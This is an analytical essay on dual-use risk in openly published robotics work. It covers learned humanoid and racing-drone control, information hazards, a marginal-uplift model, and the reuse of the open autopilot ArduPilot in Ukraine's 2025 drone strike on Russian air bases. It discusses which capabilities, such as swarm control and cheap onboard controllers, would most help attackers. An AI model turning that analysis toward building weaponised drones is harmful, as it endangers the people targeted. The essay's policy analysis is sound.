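# Dual-Use Risk in Publishing Robotics Demonstrations, and the Case For and Against Safety Review Before Release

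## How advances in robot control are made and published

Roboticists usually publish their advances openly. A group that gets a robot to do something new, or to do it better, often posts a video of the robot, a paper on the method and the software that runs it, all free online. Such a capability demonstration helps other researchers, companies and hobbyists, but it can also help people who want to build weapons, commit crimes or spy on others. Some researchers have therefore proposed checking releases for possible harms before they go out, while others see open publication as the source of the field's progress and want to leave it alone.

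### Training a robot by trial and error

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers used to derive most controllers from equations for the robot's body and its contact with the ground. Many groups now train them instead, and roboticists call the trained function a control policy.

One common way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The policy produces an action, the software scores the result with a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The goal is the policy with the largest expected total reward:

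$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones.

Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a policy to keep the Unitree H1-2, a commercial humanoid, upright when someone shoves it. The policy's inputs are things the robot can measure on board: how fast its body is turning, which way is down, the angle and speed of each joint, and the previous command. It outputs a target position for every joint, fifty times a second on the real robot, and simple motor controllers move each joint towards its target.

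Most of the design work went into the reward. The robot earns points for getting its centre of mass up to standing height and loses points for dropping. It also earns points for keeping its "capture point" under its feet. The capture point is the spot on the ground where a falling robot would have to step in order to stop the fall, and a standard formula gives it as

$$\xi = p + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/h}}$$

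where $p$ and $v$ are the horizontal position and velocity of the centre of mass, $h$ is its height and $g$ is gravity. If the centre of mass sits 0.9 metres up and drifts forward at half a metre a second, the capture point lies about 15 centimetres ahead of it. That is probably still under the feet. After a harder shove it isn't, and the robot has to step.

Training then ran for 50,000 rounds in simulation. Early on, the simulated motors had ten times the strength of the real ones, so that the policy could find ways of getting up by chance. Later the team added random starting poses and shoves of 50 to 300 newtons, and finally cut the motors back to their real strength. Without scripted responses, the simulated robot learned to absorb small pushes at the ankles, bend at the hips for moderate ones, step for large ones, and brace with its hands when the push reached 300 newtons or more. It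 got back up in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials. When the team removed both the balance signals and the staged training, the robot never got off the ground, but removing them together can't show which one mattered.

Simulation makes this affordable. A real humanoid would break long before it had fallen often enough to learn anything, whereas a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) simulated 4,000 robots at once on a single GeForce RTX 4070 Super, a card sold for gaming computers.

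### From simulation to hardware

A policy that works in simulation may fail on the real machine. Much of the remaining difficulty is in moving it across successfully, which is called sim-to-real transfer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the reasons. Simulators treat metal parts as perfectly rigid and motors as if they responded instantly. They simplify friction and contact, and they rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than they were in simulation. Worse, training can produce policies that score well only because of an error in the simulator.

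The survey separates the reality gap, meaning the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the performance gap, meaning the difference in total reward that a given policy earns in each. A perfect simulator is out of reach, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the simulator's mistakes. Hence the recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues give:

1. Build a simulation that covers everything relevant to the task.
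2. Shrink the reality gap as far as possible.
3. Choose training methods that can cope with the rest.
4. Train, ideally with massive parallelism.
5. Test on the real robot.
6. Adjust the simulation in light of the test, and retrain.

The most popular method for the third step is domain randomisation, or training across many slightly different versions of the simulated world in the hope that the real world falls within their range. For the humanoid above, Poddar and colleagues varied friction, joint stiffness and mass, added noise to the sensor readings, and delayed commands by 10 to 40 milliseconds. Researchers partly have to guess how much randomisation a given robot needs. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation performed well in one walking test, while a policy trained with randomised friction fell in some trials on sloping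 ground and stayed up in others.

Tests on real hardware also reveal problems that researchers then address in simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains robots on recorded human movement. When its final policy first ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid, the robot's ankles were too stiff. To correct this, the researchers added random roughness to the simulated ground, but only from the midpoint of the first training phase, so that the policy could learn the style of the human movements before it had to handle bumps.

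In the push-recovery case, the transfer to hardware mostly worked. The real H1-2 stood up in all ten trials from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions, with no retuning. In three trials, its joints began to oscillate after it stood up and the operators intervened. The team also reports that the robot kept its balance when shoved by hand, but gives no counts. This is a normal amount of hardware evidence for a paper of this kind, but much less than the simulated figures might suggest.

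### The parts of a release

A release is any part of such a work that its makers share. These parts differ considerably in what they contain and how much skill they take to use.

| Part | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Video or live event | The robot performing, in conditions the team chose | Anyone can watch; working out the method takes expertise |
| Paper | The method: inputs, reward, training settings, test results | Specialists, who still have to write the software |
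| Code | Programs for simulating, training and running the robot | Programmers with a suitable computer |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained policy | People with a matching robot and the code to run it |
| Training data | Recordings of sensor readings, camera images and actions | Teams that train their own policies |
| Hardware design | Drawings, parts list, assembly instructions | People with workshop tools and money for the parts |

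*Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) is among the most open humanoid publications. It presents a robot 1.11 metres tall that costs about $6,800 to build, and the team released the drawings, parts list, step-by-step assembly guide, and code for training and running it. The motors are off the shelf, a desktop 3D printer makes most of the custom parts, and the demonstration programs run directly on the finished machine. Most humanoid projects release less. Of the ten academic humanoids that Shen and colleagues compared, including their own, nine had released code, seven design files, and only four documentation for building the robot.

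A policy for the H1-2 outputs commands for that robot's joints, so its weights are of little direct use on a different robot. Someone with the training code and a model of their own robot can train a new policy, which is why the missing documentation matters.

Training data matters most for imitation learning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded movements, so no one has to design a reward. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library from Hugging Face that collects such recordings in one format. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in that format. The library also offers trained policies, each of which can be run with fewer than 40 lines of code. One popular type, ACT, runs in about 211 megabytes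 of graphics memory and can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations, but it needs retraining whenever the set-up changes.

### Preprints and the order of events

Robotics researchers often make their results public before peer review, in which other specialists judge the manuscript. They post a preprint, a manuscript not yet reviewed, on the free server arXiv, frequently with a video. A journal or conference may accept the paper later.

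The *Drone Racing* page of the Robotics and Perception Group, a laboratory at the University of Zurich, lists papers with various combinations of preprints, conference or journal versions, videos, data and code. One 2024 paper on learning to fly from camera images appears first as a preprint and again as a paper at that year's Conference on Robot Learning, with a video and a website added. Another 2024 entry has a preprint and a video but no journal or conference. For Swift, the drone that won races against human champions, the laboratory lists the article in *Nature*, videos and a dataset. A few other entries include code. The survey of sim-to-real transfer by Aljalbout and colleagues was public in October 2025, ahead of the 2026 journal volume it was written for.

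Conference and journal reviewers often judge work that is already public. They can ask for corrections or reject the paper, but they can't recall a preprint, video or code repository that thousands of people may have copied. Nobody checks for potential misuse before that earlier release either. Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist at New York University and an arms-control researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that arXiv does not screen robotics papers for misuse, and that roboticists have no incentive to assess risks before they upload software.

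### Why roboticists publish openly

Part of the reason is reproducibility, one group's ability to repeat another's result. Small differences in how people implement the same learning algorithm can change the outcome a lot, and differences between robots make this worse, as Cadene and colleagues note. A paper alone may not show whether a method works or its inventors got lucky with their settings. Another group can find out if it has the code, the data and ideally the same robot. *ToddlerBot* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a small humanoid with reproducibility as an explicit aim, which other laboratories can print and assemble for under $6,000.

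Open designs also let people who could never afford a commercial research robot take part. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a humanoid whose hardware costs under $5,000, and the cheapest arm that the LeRobot library supports costs about €225. The Arcadian team runs a chat server and a forum where builders report faults and fixes, and the fixes then go into the design.

Robot developers also rely on shared tools, above all the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software components that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. ROS passes messages between a robot's sensors, planning software and motors. It also includes ready-made programs for common jobs such as navigation, so a small team can build a complex robot without writing everything from scratch. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2* that the current version uses the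 Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change the code and pass it on without having to contribute anything back. They regard this freedom as fundamental to mass adoption because it puts no limits on how people use what they build.

ROS is widely adopted. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* puts downloads of ROS packages at 984 million for the year, and counts about 1.3 million distinct internet addresses among the downloaders in October alone. These figures are rough because most of July's data is missing and an address doesn't necessarily correspond to one person. Open Robotics also doesn't track its users, for privacy reasons, so it can't know what most of them do with the software.

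Righetti and Boulanin, who worry about misuse, still defend this system. They wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that losing open resources such as arXiv, the code-sharing site GitHub and ROS would be devastating for robotics.

### What counts as dual use, and as misuse

"Dual use" has two meanings, and people in this debate switch between them. In export control, it means having both civilian and military uses. The European Union's rules cover such items, including software and technology, according to EUR-Lex's summary of the law, *dual use export controls*. Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* adds that the definition includes items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This meaning does not imply wrongdoing. SIPRI (2021) observed that controls on dual-use exports apply to many harmless transfers, including software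 for self-driving cars.

In the broader sense, a technology is dual use if it has a good or at least neutral intended use and also a "potentially harmful" one that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin take this definition from the philosopher John Forge, but Forge (2010) wrote that the second use "is bad". Their wording covers more, since almost anything is potentially harmful, while Forge wanted a narrower definition. In the abstract of *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, he proposes considering whether people have the capacity and willingness to put a thing to bad ends, rather than the mere possibility. Under the broad definition, the push-recovery policy is dual use as soon as someone can imagine a harmful robot that needs to stay upright. Forge's test would require some evidence about who might want such a robot and whether they could build it. Below, "dual use"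 has the broad meaning unless the subject is export law, but Forge's test is more useful for judging a particular release.

Misuse is narrower than either. UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a briefing note for legislators, defines it as any unethical intended use of science, in civilian or military settings. This excludes accidents. If the humanoid topples onto a technician, that is a failure of safety engineering, and keeping the paper secret would not have prevented it. If an intruder takes over somebody's robot through a software flaw, the main remedy is better security, and Righetti and Boulanin accordingly treat hacking as a separate problem. An army that lawfully uses the same balance policy on a supply robot is making military use of it, which they also decline to equate with misuse. A gang that puts it on an armed robot to attack people is misusing it. Some cases will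 remain disputed under any definition, because people disagree about which wars and which weapons are wrongful.

### Two reasons people give for review

A pre-publication safety review is an assessment by someone other than the authors that could change what they release. The first worry behind proposals for such a review is misuse in this sense, where a paper or code repository gives a would-be attacker something he could not otherwise have had.

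The second worry is about the pace of AI progress. Some people think that AI capability in general is advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe, and that openly published capability research, meaning research whose main result is that a system can do more, adds to the speed. On this view, better learning algorithms, simulators and shared datasets are a concern even if everyone who downloads them means well. Cadene and colleagues name accelerating progress in robot learning as an aim of their library. One side counts that acceleration as a benefit of openness, while the other would like to slow it down. The two worries also apply to different work. A cheap, well-documented way to steer a small drone might matter a great deal for misuse while adding nothing new to AI, whereas a general advance in learning algorithms might add a great deal to AI capability but little to the risk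 of misuse.

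## What a published demonstration gives to someone who would misuse it

Almost every result in mobile robotics is dual use in the broad sense, so the label doesn't help anyone decide what to publish, and a rule against publishing dual-use work would stop nearly all publication in the field.

A more useful measure is marginal uplift, which is how much a release adds to what a would-be misuser could already do. Someone could use a program that flies a drone along a list of GPS coordinates to deliver a bomb, but free autopilot software such as ArduPilot can already fly a drone this way, so another such program adds almost nothing. A program that lets a cheap drone navigate by camera when GPS is jammed might add a good deal, at least until other people publish similar ones.

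### Ideas, details and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information involved, and three of his categories cover most of what a robot demonstration conveys.

An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. A robot video has this effect on a team that is considering two years of work on a running humanoid but worries that nobody can build one yet. Watching one run removes that worry and gives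 the team a rough idea of what hardware is enough.

A data hazard, in Bostrom's sense, comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. In robotics, this includes both the recipe in a paper (the reward, training settings and parts list) and runnable code and model weights. A reader has to understand the recipe to use it, whereas people run software every day that they don't understand.

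An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and anyone who points out the promising ones shortens that search. A widely watched demonstration also signals to an organisation with a budget what is worth funding. The organisation's engineers may have known about the papers for years without persuading anyone to pay for a project.

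Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but explicitly leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information, so nobody can use his list alone to argue for secrecy. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A laboratory that announces it is withholding its code for safety reasons takes some of that risk.

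### Putting the parts into a formula

The added harm from a release has three factors:

$$\Delta H = N \times \Delta p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of actors who would try to cause a certain kind of harm, $\Delta p$ is how much the release raises each one's chance of success, and $D$ is the harm done per success, measured in deaths, money or another suitable unit. If 100 groups would attempt some kind of attack, and a release raises each group's chance of success from 2% to 3%, one more attack succeeds on average. These numbers are invented, and for most real releases $N$ and $\Delta p$ would be guesses too. The formula is still useful for identifying which guess the conclusion depends on.

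Against the added harm stand the benefits of the release, $B$, and any gain to defenders, $G$. Publishing does more good than harm if

$$B + G > \Delta H$$

Defenders gain when they can act on the same information. An airport's security staff might learn from a paper on drone racing how fast drones can now fly without a pilot, and choose equipment accordingly. Whether this outweighs the attackers' gain depends a lot on who can react faster, and replacing detection equipment at an airport is slow.

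The simple version treats $N$ as fixed, which is wrong if the release draws new people in. The added harm is then the difference between the totals with and without the release:

$$\Delta H = (N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0) \times D$$

If the release in the example also attracts 50 more groups, it leads to 2.5 extra successes (150 × 3% minus 100 × 2%) instead of one. Attention then accounts for more than half of the added harm, although the release contains the same technical help as before.

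Uplift also varies between actors, so one should estimate it separately for each kind and add up the results. An army may have engineers who can rebuild a method from a paper, or even from a video, so working code gives them little beyond saved time. A lone attacker who can't program might get nothing from the paper but a lot from the code. Uplift also lasts only until someone else would have published the method. If another laboratory would have done so eight months later, the release is responsible for the harm added in those eight months, not for all the harm ever done with the method.

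### How Swift works

Swift, the racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, is a good test because its makers published their methods in detail but deliberately withheld the software. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an 870-gram four-rotor drone that races using only its onboard sensors and computer. Human racers fly the same kind of drone by watching live video from its camera.

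One half of the software works out where the drone is. A commercial tracking camera estimates the drone's movement from images and measurements of acceleration and rotation, but the estimate drifts badly at high speed. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of the racing gates in the picture, and the program compares them with a map of the track.

The other half is the control policy, a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. It takes in 31 numbers, which describe the drone's own motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It puts out four: the total thrust and how fast to turn about each of three axes. The reward at each step is

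$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

The first term rewards getting closer to the next gate, the second rewards pointing the camera at it, and the third rewards smooth commands. The last subtracts 5 when the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

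That policy alone would not have won races, because of the reality gap. To measure the gap, the team flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while external motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They compared the recording with the drone's sensor readings and the simulator's predictions, added models of both errors to the simulator, and trained the policy a little further. This step seems to have been decisive. In simulated tests with realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, none of three alternative methods, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, finished a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift, since the alternatives had no real flight data. When the team gave them the same noise model, they did better, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

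In June 2022, Swift raced three champions, each of whom had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races, beating Alex Vanover in five of nine, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine. Its best three-lap time was 17.465 seconds, and Kaufmann and colleagues give the best human time, Vanover's, as 17.956 seconds. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the races are better evidence that it was at champion level than that it was superior. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

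Swift did much worse than human pilots in conditions it had not trained for. According to *Challenge Accepted*, the University of Zurich's press release on the races, the drone failed when, for example, the room was too bright. It had also never learned to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot keeps flying if the drone still works. It took no account of its opponent, flying every lap as fast as it could even when it was far enough ahead to slow down safely.

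### What the Swift team released and what it withheld

| Part | Status | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Free to read | Equations, reward terms, network sizes, training settings, makes of the main components |
| Pseudocode | Public | The training process and algorithms in outline, which a programmer must turn into software |
| Race recordings | Public | Motion-capture data from the races, with code for analysing them |
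| Full source code | Withheld | Nothing |

The article's code-availability statement gives "to safeguard against potential misuse" as a reason for the last row. The statement covers the full source code associated with the research but doesn't mention the trained weights. It also doesn't specify what misuse the team had in mind or any conditions for getting access.

Much of what Swift runs on was already public. The frame follows an open hardware design called Agilicious. The motor control comes from Betaflight, free firmware that human racers use, and the training environment uses a free Google library called TensorFlow Agents. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, dates from 2017. The team withheld the program that ties these together, including its simulator and the models of sensor error.

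That program probably wouldn't have helped someone without robotics experience, who would still have needed a similar drone, a set of gates and a motion-capture system around the place where he wanted to fly. It is hard to imagine an attacker setting up such a system around a target. A well-funded military laboratory could have written the program itself. The program would have helped those in between most, such as a small firm or an armed group with a few good programmers, because it might have saved them months. That saving was real in 2023, but it has probably shrunk now that software can do more of the work of turning pseudocode into a program.

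The decision also made the work harder to reproduce, since other researchers can't rerun the exact program. The Swift team presumably thought this was justified. Readers can't check that judgement because the team didn't specify, in the published record, which harm it expected to prevent.

### Racing drones since Swift

Withholding the code did not keep other specialists from reaching this level of performance for long. *On Your Own*, published in October 2025, reports that a racing drone beat professional pilots in a hall with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in a hall without any, where nobody could use exact position data to tune the drone.

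A team from Delft University of Technology had gone further that April. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's drone, which won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi using one forward-looking camera and a motion sensor. The organisers supplied the drones and set up the track, which had no motion-capture system, and teams could not measure the gates precisely beforehand. MonoRace reached 28.2 metres per second, or about 102 kilometres per hour, compared with about 22 metres per second for Swift on a smaller track. Its best time for two laps of an 11-gate course was 16.56 seconds.

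MonoRace also beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats, though none of the three recorded a finishing time against it, presumably because they crashed or dropped out. MonoRace recorded no time in the final either. Still, its semi-final time of 16.59 seconds was well ahead of the fastest human time listed for the knockout races, 19.14 seconds.

The Zurich team had measured the reality gap, while the Delft team trained its policy to tolerate it. The Delft team trained most of its policies in simulation, varying the drone's properties by 40% or more, and then flew the real drone without retraining them on real flight data. The policy has three layers of 64 units, small enough to run 500 times a second on the chip that normally just stabilises the drone. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* quotes Delft researcher Guido de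 Croon as saying that the varied training lets the network control different drones. If so, the weights would transfer to other hardware more easily than those of a policy made for one humanoid, and releasing them would help a stranger more.

Delft's success is only weak evidence about what ordinary misusers can do. Its laboratory had won the main drone-racing contest of 2019 and had spent several years developing the type of controller it used, starting from research on landing spacecraft. It may have needed little from the Swift paper except to know that champions could be beaten.

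### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people pick up by doing something and can't easily write down. A cook following a good recipe for the first time may still ruin the dish, because they can't tell from the recipe how the dough should feel. Robotics involves a lot of tacit knowledge, much of it about how machines break.

The Delft drone's accelerometer, for example, could measure up to 16 times the force of gravity. Hard turns and vibration pushed it past that limit, its readings became wildly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position and crashed. The team had the software substitute predicted accelerations whenever the sensor hit its limit. The long camera cables also bent under load and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. Crashes and repairs regularly changed the angle of the camera on its flexible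 mount, so after each one the team flew a cautious lap and an algorithm calculated the new angle from pictures of the gates.

Bahnam and colleagues have written down what was tacit knowledge about these repairs, so a reader who encounters the same fault can look up the remedy. Someone with a different sensor or frame will probably encounter different faults, however, and must be able to recognise them.

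The Abu Dhabi competition gives a rough idea of how much such skill matters. Every team flew hardware that the organisers supplied, and the Swift paper had been public for more than a year and a half. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's entry, which finished on the podium in several events. Its top speed in the main time trial was 43.2 kilometres per hour, less than half of MonoRace's. Some of the difference may come from a choice to fly safely or from a different design, rather than from know-how. But access to the literature did not make this team of specialists as good as MonoRace's.

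This is the main reason why a paper usually takes more engineering to use for harm than maintained software does. When users of a maintained program report a fault, somebody corrects it, and everyone who downloads the next version gets the correction, even if they never knew about the fault. The program may also come with sensible default settings, instructions for common hardware and a forum where users can ask questions. The Zurich team benefited from this when it used Betaflight instead of writing its own motor control. Research code that a student uploaded and then abandoned lies somewhere between a paper and maintained software. It can take an expert days to get it running, and it may never run on another machine.

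A capability does not seem to become available to everyone as soon as its code is public. If the code is poor, $\Delta p$ may be tiny for anyone outside the field. A project that adds nothing scientifically new can still raise $\Delta p$ a lot by making an old method easy to use.

### How useful fast racing is to an attacker

The researchers describe the military value of this work differently. The University of Zurich's press release lists forest monitoring, space exploration, filming and rescue drones in burning buildings. In it, Davide Scaramuzza, who heads the Zurich laboratory, argues that faster flight makes a drone more useful because its battery life is short. Bahnam and colleagues write that very fast flight immediately suggests offensive and defensive military applications, though they hope and expect that the main uses will be civilian.

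Racing skill probably gives an attacker little. The hard part of a race is turning at the physical limit through gates of known shape and position, which a drone attacking a parked vehicle in an open field doesn't need to do. Agility would help inside a building or a wood, but MonoRace's vision depends heavily on the rectangular shape of the gates, and there are no gates in those places. Bahnam and colleagues describe comparing the camera's view with a map of the gates, although Live Science reported that the drone flew without a preloaded map of the course. The drone also couldn't detect other aircraft, and in a race with four drones in the air, it caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

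Some components look more useful than the whole. MonoRace's approach is easier to use elsewhere because it needed only the drone's own camera and sensors, while Swift needed motion capture to prepare for its track. Bahnam and colleagues, writing with civilian robots in mind, point out that a controller that fits on a cheap chip could go into very small, cheap machines. Demand clearly exists, since semi-autonomous drones that use AI for navigation and targeting already play a large part in the war between Russia and Ukraine. An engineer who builds such drones might take the method for handling a saturated sensor and ignore the rest.

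The same component can help defenders, because a drone that intercepts another drone has to be fast and agile. Intercepting resembles racing more than bombing does, so $G$ is larger for this research than for many other kinds, although someone would first have to solve the problem of seeing the other drone.

### A robot sprint in Beijing

A demonstration can attract military attention without showing how to build the machine. Walia (2026) reports in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that a humanoid named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The race itself showed spectators only that a two-legged machine could run that fast on a track. In Bostrom's terms, it was an idea hazard and an attention hazard, but it revealed hardly any data.

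Two days after the Games ended, PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's army, called on researchers to move advanced technologies faster from laboratories to military training grounds, for use in robotic "combatants". Reuters reported this in *From dance floor to war*, a September 2026 investigation based on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents.

The newspaper drew its lesson from the Games as a whole, so a public show gave someone in the army's press an argument for going faster. This is consistent with an attention hazard, but the timing doesn't show that the sprint set off a military programme.

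But the programme began before the race. Reuters traces the rise in Chinese military interest to 2024, when two military research institutions hosted a forum with a session on humanoids. The army put out a tender for a humanoid robot in May 2025, and a month later its main research university held a robot contest that simulated infiltration behind enemy lines. In July 2025, PLA Daily argued that humanoids might move from supporting combat to "primary combat". Two months before the Games, the army budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data for humanoids.

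Showing that the sprint changed anything would require evidence of later decisions that would otherwise have been delayed or never made, such as a larger budget or a new tender that cites the Games. A newspaper editorial is not such a decision. Secrecy would not have kept the army uninformed, because Chinese firms made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and the army could buy the machines or visit the factories. The public race therefore probably helped the army only a little. Whether the army's interest counts as misuse is a separate dispute, since the United States Army also runs a humanoid competition.

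The race may also have exaggerated what humanoids can do. Walia, a robotics researcher, writes that the mechanical problems are largely solved, but Reuters gathered evidence that humanoids still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit, and it cites Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote of unresolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. A straight, flat track avoids most of these problems, so someone who funds a project because of the sprint could be disappointed. A misleading demonstration might even divert money from more dangerous machines.

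Walia worries more about shared software than about the race. In his essay, which Down To Earth also printed, he argues that public simulators, tools and datasets let a dedicated adversary with enough skill replicate advanced robot behaviour relatively easily. He wants governments to protect the software and training pipelines as they already protect certain chips. The risk depends heavily on how many people have that skill. If few do, open tools mainly help the actors who were already closest to succeeding, and $\Delta p$ is small for the rest. If the tools keep getting easier to use, his argument gets stronger each year.

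### A surgical robot, a swarm and a parkour video

Suppose a team trains a robot to stitch soft tissue and releases the policy. The policy is dual-use in the broad sense, because a robot that can stitch tissue could also injure someone. But misusing it would require a surgical robot and a person positioned under it, and anyone who had both could do harm more simply. $N$ and $\Delta p$ are therefore close to zero, while the benefit to patients could be large. The answer could change if the method worked for delicate handwork in general on cheap arms. One would then have to judge the general method, even if the paper's title called it surgical.

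Swarm flight is more worrying. Without it, an attacker with fifty cheap drones needs many pilots or has to fly the drones a few at a time. Software that lets one person direct all fifty removes that limit, and $D$ grows with the size of the swarm. Companies already fly hundreds of drones in light shows along preplanned paths, so a new release adds uplift to the extent that its drones can respond to events, avoid each other without a central computer, and work outdoors on hardware that anyone can buy. A paper on a dozen drones in a motion-capture hall offers little of this, but a maintained software package for common autopilots might offer nearly all of it, even with no new science. Armies with their own engineers would gain less from the package than small groups would, so a reviewer would want to consider the small groups first.

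A video of a four-legged robot vaulting over obstacles looks threatening. It proves that a robot can do this, and competing laboratories may learn from it which approach to try, but it doesn't help the owner of a commercial robot dog make his own machine jump. Releasing the weights and code for his model of robot would. The harm this adds depends on what he could do with a jumping robot that he couldn't do with a flying drone, which gets over a wall more cheaply. If he could do very little more, the full release adds little harm, however alarming the video looks, and a software update that makes drone swarms easier to fly deserves more of a reviewer's time.

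## How open robotics work has been reused for weapons

Armies and armed groups already use a good deal of open robotics software. Most documented cases involve drones, and the software had usually been in use for years and had many maintainers before anyone reported it in a weapon.

### ArduPilot and the attack on Russian air bases

ArduPilot is a free autopilot, a program that keeps a vehicle stable and can steer it along a planned route. It began as a hobby project. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, built an early prototype with a Lego Mindstorms kit and launched a website for amateur drone builders in 2007, according to Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. Volunteers have extended the program since. The ArduPilot website now lists versions for multirotor aircraft, planes, ground vehicles, airships and submarines, and the licence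 lets anyone run and change the code.

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked air bases across Russia with more than 100 small drones that it had smuggled into the country on trucks. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives the American estimate as about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed. 404 Media, in *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, wrote that the attack had wiped out a third of Russia's long-range bombers, which is much closer to Ukraine's count than to the American one.

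404 Media also reported that the drones ran ArduPilot. Rudra thought this was clear from the videos of the operation, and two of the project's founders assumed it in their posts. This is decent evidence, though a statement from the people who prepared the drones would be stronger.

It is harder to tell how much ArduPilot contributed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that each drone had its own pilot, so the autopilot was assisting a person. The planners also had 18 months, and they could probably have used another open autopilot if ArduPilot had not existed. ArduPilot itself may therefore have added little. Open autopilots as a class could still have helped a great deal, because without them the planners would have had to buy or write one.

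Anderson wrote on LinkedIn that the program had been "launched from my basement 18 years ago" and added, "Crazy." His co-founder Jason Short posted on X that he would never have predicted this and "just wanted to make flying robots". Neither man condemned the attack in these posts.

### Whom ArduPilot's code of conduct binds

In January 2018, well before this, the ArduPilot project published a code of conduct in which developers promise not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot, 2018). They also promise to try to understand the purpose of any development work that might lead to a weapon. Contributors may not change the code to support weaponisation, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it.

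The weapons rules in the code of conduct apply all the time, while most of the code applies only inside the project or when someone is representing it. A contributor who works for an arms company therefore can't claim that the job is separate. The maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the contributor, temporarily or permanently.

People accept ArduPilot's code of conduct when they join the development team, and the heaviest penalty for breaking it is exclusion from the project. Downloading the software doesn't require agreeing to the code, so Ukraine's security service did not violate it by using the program. A Ukrainian contributor who flew one of the drones would have violated it, because its rules on weapons make no exception for self-defence.

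The word "knowingly" also matters, because a developer who fixes a navigation fault fixes it for everyone, including people whose drones carry explosives, and he doesn't break the code as long as he didn't set out to help them. The developers can refuse to write the parts that only a weapon needs, but most of an autopilot consists of parts that armed and ordinary drones both need.

The developers seem to know this. In a forum thread from before the attack, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked whether they were aware of military use. Someone replied on the team's behalf that it had voted to keep the project out of weapons, that people still used ArduPilot as a weapon in many conflicts, and that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. The same person acknowledged that there can be little difference between a weapon and search-and-rescue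 equipment, which the project does support. Other participants disagreed with each other. One had become selective about whom he helped, while another defended the use of armed drones by people under attack. The last person to post asked for the thread to be closed before anyone listed more ways to turn ArduPilot into a weapon.

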